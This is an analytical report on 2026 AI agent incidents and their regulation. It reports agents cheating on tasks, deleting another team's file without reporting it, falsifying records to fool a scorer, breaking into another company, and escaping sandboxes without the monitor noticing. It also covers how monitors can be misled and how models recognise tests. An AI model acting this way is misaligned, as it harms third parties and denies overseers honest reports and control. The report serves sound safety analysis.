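Controlled tests give better rates, because testers know how many times each agent ran. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on ordinary tasks that offered chances to cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team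 was still using and finished without reporting this. The figures below for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
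| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models in the table cheat least, which is evidence that cheating does not simply increase with ability. Rates differ widely even among models from the same company, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But a low rate still matters at scale. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs and completes 10,000 similar tasks a day will cheat in about 80 of them.

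Telling an agent not to cheat helps only partly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Four models, however, cheated more when told not to. Such counts can also miss cases, and AISI treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as minimums.

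Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. It reported that the rate fell from 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

### Agents are becoming harder to monitor

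Better monitoring would probably have limited the damage at Hugging Face. A monitor is usually a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action or alert a person. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitors depend on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

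One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified topics out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

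AISI also instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. A pre-release Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without an alert in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. If the refusal rate was the same in that sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

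These results are compatible with the improvement Anthropic found, because Anthropic measured how often a model crossed a boundary without being told to, while AISI measured how well it could avoid detection when told to escape. Mythos 5.2 seems much less inclined than Mythos 5 to leave a sandbox, but better at doing so undetected. Operators therefore depend more on the model behaving well and less on their ability to catch it when it doesn't.

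Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its past incidents, one that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The filters against hacking in Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied closely, while the filters against dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked only two.

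### Tests that a model can recognise

A test predicts later behaviour only if the system behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. CT scanners and drugs meet this condition, but patients and doctors can react to being in a drug trial, so researchers often hide from them who is receiving the drug. Hiding a test from a language model is much harder because the model has to read the test to take it.

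Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be being tested. AISI reported that in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen's software for detecting emissions tests. But engineers wrote that software deliberately, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. Evaluation awareness can arise in a language model without anyone programming it, and no single piece of code contains it.

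Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of situations that look like tests and in 10% of others. If every test looks like a test, testers will measure a rate of about 1%, however many tests they run. A larger sample reduces random error, as it does in a drug trial, but it does not remove this bias.

Testers could compare cases in which a model mentions that it may be in a test with cases in which it does not. But if the model mentions this 96% of the time, only 40 of every 1,000 cases will be without a mention. If it misbehaved in 3% of those 40, testers would expect to see about one case of misbehaviour. The model might also have recognised some of the 40 as tests without writing this down.

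Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.2's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a model that could not recognise a test. None of this shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse outside tests, because a model can suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion.

Evaluation awareness can also cause harm when a model mistakes a real situation for a test. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model attacked real systems while its reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Training a model to behave well whenever it detects a test would not have helped in this case.

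### Three readings of the same evidence

Some people regard these incidents as an early loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face case, calls it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) and fears it may be the last one. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". Researchers who studied the case told reporters that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Axios, 2026). If they are right, serious incidents will continue after developers fix the known faults, as agents find new ways around restrictions and operators take longer to notice.

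Others see these failures as engineering faults that developers are already reducing. The worst incidents happened in tests with safeguards off, and several began with a configuration error or a warning that nobody followed up. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks attempted escapes before they take effect and alerts a person. If this view is right, failure rates should keep falling from one model to the next, and serious incidents should be rare wherever ordinary safeguards are in place.

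In these incidents, an open internet connection allowed Mythos 5 to reach real companies, but it did not make the model attack them. Anthropic similarly says that Claude should behave well even when other layers of protection fail.

Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra offer a third explanation in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). Archer is a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford. They argue that the idea of rogue AI is contradictory because it requires a system intelligent enough to handle any situation but unable to see that carrying out an instruction literally has become absurd. A person who keeps meeting obstacles can step back and ask whether the plan still makes sense. Archer and Suhendra think this ability is part of general intelligence, and that language models lack it. They call the models "plot extenders" because they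 continue whatever story the preceding text has started. On this view, the incidents show a limit to AI's generality.

The Hugging Face case gives some support to Archer and Suhendra's account. Agents kept working on tasks that may have been impossible, and attacked another company for no gain in score. The account predicts that better models will still keep working on a task when they should question it, and that giving them more tools or data will not fix this. It also gives little reason to expect an AI system to form lasting aims of its own.

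The contradiction that Archer and Suhendra claim to find is less convincing. People can see that a plan is harmful and carry it out anyway, so a capable AI system might also recognise what its operators meant and act otherwise. Some agents did object to the break-in and stop. Archer and Suhendra could reply that objecting is also a familiar kind of story, but then it is hard to say what behaviour would prove them wrong. Even if they are right, an agent without judgement can do great damage, as Knight Capital's trading software did.

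The record so far supports the view that operators have lost control of AI systems, but only to a limited extent. They lost control of some agents for days, in settings with weak safeguards, and then regained it. Developers have since reduced the behaviour in their own tests, but those tests have also become harder to trust.

### The strike on a school in Minab

AI can also contribute to harm without exceeding its instructions. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.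 The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

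Both statements could be true and the press accounts could still be broadly right. Software can process old information correctly and produce a dangerous recommendation, which a person then approves. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. This does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because several teams may have reviewed targets at once and planners may have chosen many of them beforehand. But at such a pace, human approval can become a formality. Measures of cheating or sandbox escapes would not detect this problem, because it comes from how much people rely on the system and how carefully they check it.

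### Evidence that would decide between the readings

The most informative evidence would be a serious incident that occurred while the usual safeguards were working. If agents broke into other companies' systems despite monitoring and proper isolation, it would be hard to keep blaming faulty test environments. Years of heavy use without such an incident would favour the engineering explanation, provided someone was looking carefully enough to find one.

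Developers could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. If Mythos 5.2 crossed boundaries in about 3% of similar situations in use, evaluation awareness would matter less than people fear. A much higher rate would mean that testing accounted for part of the improvement. The situations would have to be similar because a model's behaviour can vary greatly from one situation to another. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, but it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time when Anthropic recreated the earlier incident.

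OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and asking for clarification or stopping. Giving these models unfamiliar kinds of impossible task would help to test Archer and Suhendra's argument. If the models also stopped on those tasks, they would show something close to the judgement that Archer and Suhendra say they lack. If they stopped only on tasks like those in training, the argument would look stronger.

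Concealment from operators would be the clearest sign of a deeper loss of control. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of earlier cases, includes 25 that involved both overreach and deception, but none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents at Hugging Face went further and successfully tried out ways of falsifying their own records. The agents did this to fool a scoring program that they wrongly thought would check their methods. It would be much more alarming if an agent falsified its records outside any test to stop people from correcting it.

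Developers hold most of this evidence. Platformer points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish as much as it did. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to August. METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved in an incident, under what conditions and with which safeguards (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Anthropic has since agreed to let METR examine its four incidents, along with records from outside the periods when they occurred.

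## Is there time to learn from mistakes, as there was before?

OpenAI's staff shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the company has since improved its monitoring. Most technologies became safer in a similar way, after people noticed harm and worked out how to prevent it. Laws usually came much later. With AI, waiting that long could be more dangerous, because the technology may change greatly before laws are passed and some mistakes may be impossible to undo.

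### How long earlier rules took

The table below shows the number of years from an early, well-documented harm to the first national law that required safety measures. All the cases are American except the last. The final two columns repeat the count from another reasonable starting point.

| Technology | First recognised harm | National safety law | Gap in years | Another possible start | Gap in years |
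|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1816, explosion of the *Washington* | 1838 | 22 | 1824, an explosion in New York harbour leads Congress to consider a law | 14 |
| X-ray machines | 1896, burns | 1968 | 72 | 1944, death notices link X-ray work to leukaemia | 24 |
| Medicines | 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide | 1938 | 1 | 1848, Congress acts against adulterated imports | 90 |
| Cars | 1899, first recorded death of a pedestrian | 1966 | 67 | 1965, a best-selling book blames car design | 1 |
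| Internet-connected devices (Britain) | 2016, Mirai attacks | 2022 | 6 | 1988, Morris worm | 34 |

With a different starting point, the gap for medicines grows from one year to 90, while the gap for cars shrinks from 67 years to one. People can therefore make governments look slow by counting from the first victim, or prompt by counting from the scandal just before the law. The end point also matters, because Congress regulated the labelling and purity of medicines in 1906 but did not require companies to show that a new drug was safe until 1938. For AI, the most useful count probably starts when experts know enough to write a sensible rule, since any delay after that is largely a political choice.

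The steamboat *Washington* exploded on the Ohio River in 1816, killing at least eight people. Many more boilers burst over the next two decades, and engineers disagreed about the cause. Some blamed an explosive gas that supposedly formed inside the boiler. In 1830 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia began experiments, partly funded by the federal government, that disproved the gas theory. Congress passed its first law on the problem in July 1838, 22 years after the *Washington* explosion and less than three months after the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed around 150 people. The law required regular inspections but did not define a sound boiler or specify what inspectors had to know. Explosions continued, and in 1852, 36 years after the *Washington* explosion, Congress passed a much stronger law that required pressure tests and licensed engineers and set up a federal inspection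 service.

In September 1899 an electric taxi in New York hit Henry Bliss as he stepped off a streetcar, and he died the next day. States soon began to register cars and license drivers, but no federal law covered car design. Bad driving often caused crashes, as manufacturers said, but the car's design was the reason a steering column could impale the driver. From the 1940s Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot, showed that a vehicle's design strongly affects whether its occupants survive. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* brought this argument to the public in 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee in 1966. Congress passed a federal car safety law that year without a single vote against it in either chamber.

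### Why some gaps were short

The one-year gap for medicines had unusual causes. Everyone who died had swallowed the same product within a few weeks, chemists could identify the poison, and the FDA already had inspectors who could trace the bottles. Connected devices were a similar case. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying about 60 factory-set passwords, then used them to knock major websites offline. Its author published the code, so anyone could see how it worked. Britain issued a voluntary code of practice in 2018 and four years later passed a law containing its main points, including a ban on shared default passwords.

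Regulation of X-rays was slow to follow the harm because a cancer might appear 30 years after the exposure. Car crashes killed people immediately, but usually one or two at a time and in different places, and each crash had a driver to blame. About a million Americans had died on the roads by the end of 1951, 15 years before the federal car safety law.

Leaded petrol had both problems, and the industry was determined to keep selling it. Five workers who made the lead additive at a New Jersey refinery died in 1924. Sales stopped briefly, then resumed after a government committee found no good reason to ban the fuel. For the next four decades, companies that profited from the additive paid for most of the research on its safety. The federal government did not limit lead in petrol until 1973.

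AI incidents resemble both groups. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim, and investigators could read records of what the agents did. But no federal agency could order changes, and the developer held most of the evidence. Gradual harms, such as people trusting AI advice too much, would be spread among millions of users and hard to trace to any product.

### How fast AI is improving

A six-year gap matters more if the technology changes greatly in that time. The best recent evidence on the pace of AI comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers models' capabilities but not how many people use them.

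Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a study in which METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR used an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's models has risen about 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

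METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration by helping with the research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year.

The estimate covers tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may be slower. Outsiders also can't check much of the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. But even the lower figure of 1.4 would be a problem for lawmakers. If models improve twice as fast as before, lawmakers who take two years to write a law have to anticipate what used to be four years of progress. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared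 19 months later, so negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply until more than six and a half years after the proposal.

Companies' own warning systems can lag too. Anthropic has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, meant to give early warning of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models.

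Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work, reporting in October that it had seen no significant speed-up and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Yet in an interview the following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI did most of the work on 91% of the company's code changes in September, up from about 44% in April, but people still had to guide or contribute to around 88% of changes.

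Both accounts may be correct. AI could do a growing share of the work while progress stays steady, if each improvement is harder to find than the last or if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Kavukcuoglu also used the term for AI that assists human scientists, which does much less than AI that replaces them. The index, which shows steady progress, is better evidence about the pace than a chief executive's remark, though it may not reflect changes in the most recent months.

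### How fast people are adopting it

Surveys from 2025 suggest that AI adoption has grown more slowly than AI capability. Gallup found in the third quarter that 45% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 10% used it daily. The US Census Bureau found that roughly one business in ten was using AI to produce goods or services. Early in the year, about a third of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used ChatGPT at least once. These figures are now more than a year old, and they mostly describe chatbots rather than agents.

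Revenue is a more recent but indirect measure. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from a change in which company dominates. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company grows 3.5-fold and another of the same size grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold. The next year, the combined rate rises again because the faster company now makes up most of the total, even though neither company has sped up. Revenue can also rise because existing customers run more agents, so it does not measure how many new people or firms use AI.

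Slow adoption gives society time to deal with job losses. But it does not hold back attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede, and it does not prevent accidents inside a laboratory, such as the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The dispute over recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement makes progress accelerate only if researchers' productivity grows faster than the work needed to build each new generation of models. Suppose a new generation takes 12 months to build and makes researchers 1.5 times as productive. If the next generation needs 1.3 times as much work, it will take about 10.4 months (12 × 1.3/1.5), and if the pattern continues, each generation will arrive sooner than the last. If the next generation needs 1.6 times as much work, it will take 12.8 months, and progress will slow down even though AI is helping.

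The AI Futures Project now thinks the acceleration will prevail. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. The forecasts changed sharply after METR's assessment.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI has progressed about 1.7 times as fast as it did historically. This is roughly the normal pace plus 80% of the extra speed METR found (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company that had one would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than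 on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Most of the methods behind the new forecasts point to 2027. One extends the recent trend in how well models choose promising research directions, and another extends Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated. A third, based on employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, gives mid-2028. But the methods are not fully independent, because several rely on data from one company, and METR's report was the largest influence on the forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

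In his July keynote, Narayanan said that he takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because organisations change slowly. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer can check, where models have improved rapidly, and open-ended research, where they have not yet succeeded. METR's estimate is consistent with this, since it covers only well-specified tasks.

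The two sides could both be right, because they are mostly forecasting different things. A company might automate its research in 2027 while most hospitals and government offices work much as before in 2028. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when a capability exists, when it changes the physical world, and when people can no longer change the outcome. Narayanan's history of electricity and computers is good evidence about how quickly a capability changes the world, but it is of little use for predicting the point of no return, which could come while daily life still looks ordinary.

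The AI Futures Project has made its central forecast fairly easy to check. The forecast will have failed if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and nobody has substantially slowed development. Anthropic's six-week delay would do little to excuse a miss, since the group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The group also checks its old predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate later revised to about 75%. Their scenario was too aggressive about that year, and by their own account they were then too cautious about 2026.

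Narayanan and his colleagues run tests in which AI agents write papers. If expert reviewers began to accept those papers, that would count against the group's view of what AI can do. The group's claim about society would be wrong if a laboratory breakthrough led within months to mass unemployment, or to AI running large parts of medicine or law. This second claim is harder to test because it has no date, and because Narayanan makes an exception for a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, which is what his opponents predict.

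### Whether a warning shot would be enough

Some people expect a limited AI disaster, which they call a warning shot, to frighten governments into acting before a much larger one. The US drug laws of 1938 and 1962 are the best precedents. Congress acted in 1962 even though thalidomide had harmed few children in the United States, because Americans could see the harm it had done in other countries.

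But the elixir led quickly to a law partly because a bill had already been before Congress for five years. Dozens of steamboat accidents came before the 1838 law, and that law was weak. A disaster can also lead to a rule that solves the wrong problem. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, lawmakers required ships to carry more lifeboats. The *Eastland*, a passenger ship that was already unstable, took on extra boats and rafts, and in July 1915 it rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people.

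A frightening event may even speed up a race. Two weeks after the destruction of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. A government that sees AI agents break into a company might similarly decide it needs such agents.

The incidents of 2026 are an early test of the argument. Companies learned from them within weeks or months by improving monitors and restricting internet access in tests. Politicians have mostly talked about the problem. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but it has not become law, as Reason reports in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). An October AP-NORC poll,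 *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, suggests that the public is uneasy. By early December, the federal government's tests of advanced models were still voluntary.

Less than five months had passed since the break-in at Hugging Face, too little time to call the argument refuted. Congress took about eight months to respond to the elixir deaths, and an equally quick response to the break-in would come in March 2027. But there is reason to doubt Congress will act that quickly, since the break-in injured nobody, most voters do not use Hugging Face, and reformers disagree about whether they want incident reports, approval before release or a complete halt. A warning has to be serious enough to overcome such disagreements, but mild enough that society can recover.

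### When the first serious accident cannot be undone

People can learn from accidents only if they survive them and can still change what they are doing. If one serious AI accident in 20 were irreversible, lawmakers who acted after the first would have a 5% chance of being too late. The chance that at least one accident was irreversible would rise to 23% (1 − 0.95^5) if they waited for five, and to 64% if they waited for 20, as they did with steamboats. These figures assume that every accident carries the same risk, and they would be higher if later accidents involved more capable systems.

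An accident can be irreversible without threatening humanity. Nobody could recall the virus that killed France's rabbits, and the same is true of an open-weight model after its release. If such a model later turns out to help people make biological weapons, its developer can apply the lesson to its next model but cannot withdraw the copies people already have.

People can learn some things from near misses and from tests on isolated computers, with less harm than from real accidents, and developers can release a model to a few users first. When even one failure would be unacceptable, people have to work out the danger beforehand. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody could safely test this, so Hans Bethe and other physicists did calculations, which showed that the burning air would lose heat too quickly for the reaction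 to spread. The first atomic test, in 1945, proved them right.

Such calculations can also be wrong. In March 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The physicists in both cases had well-tested equations for how atomic nuclei behave. AI developers have nothing comparable for predicting what a new model will do. Before an irreversible step such as publishing a model's weights, they therefore have to rely heavily on tests that the model may be able to distinguish from real use.
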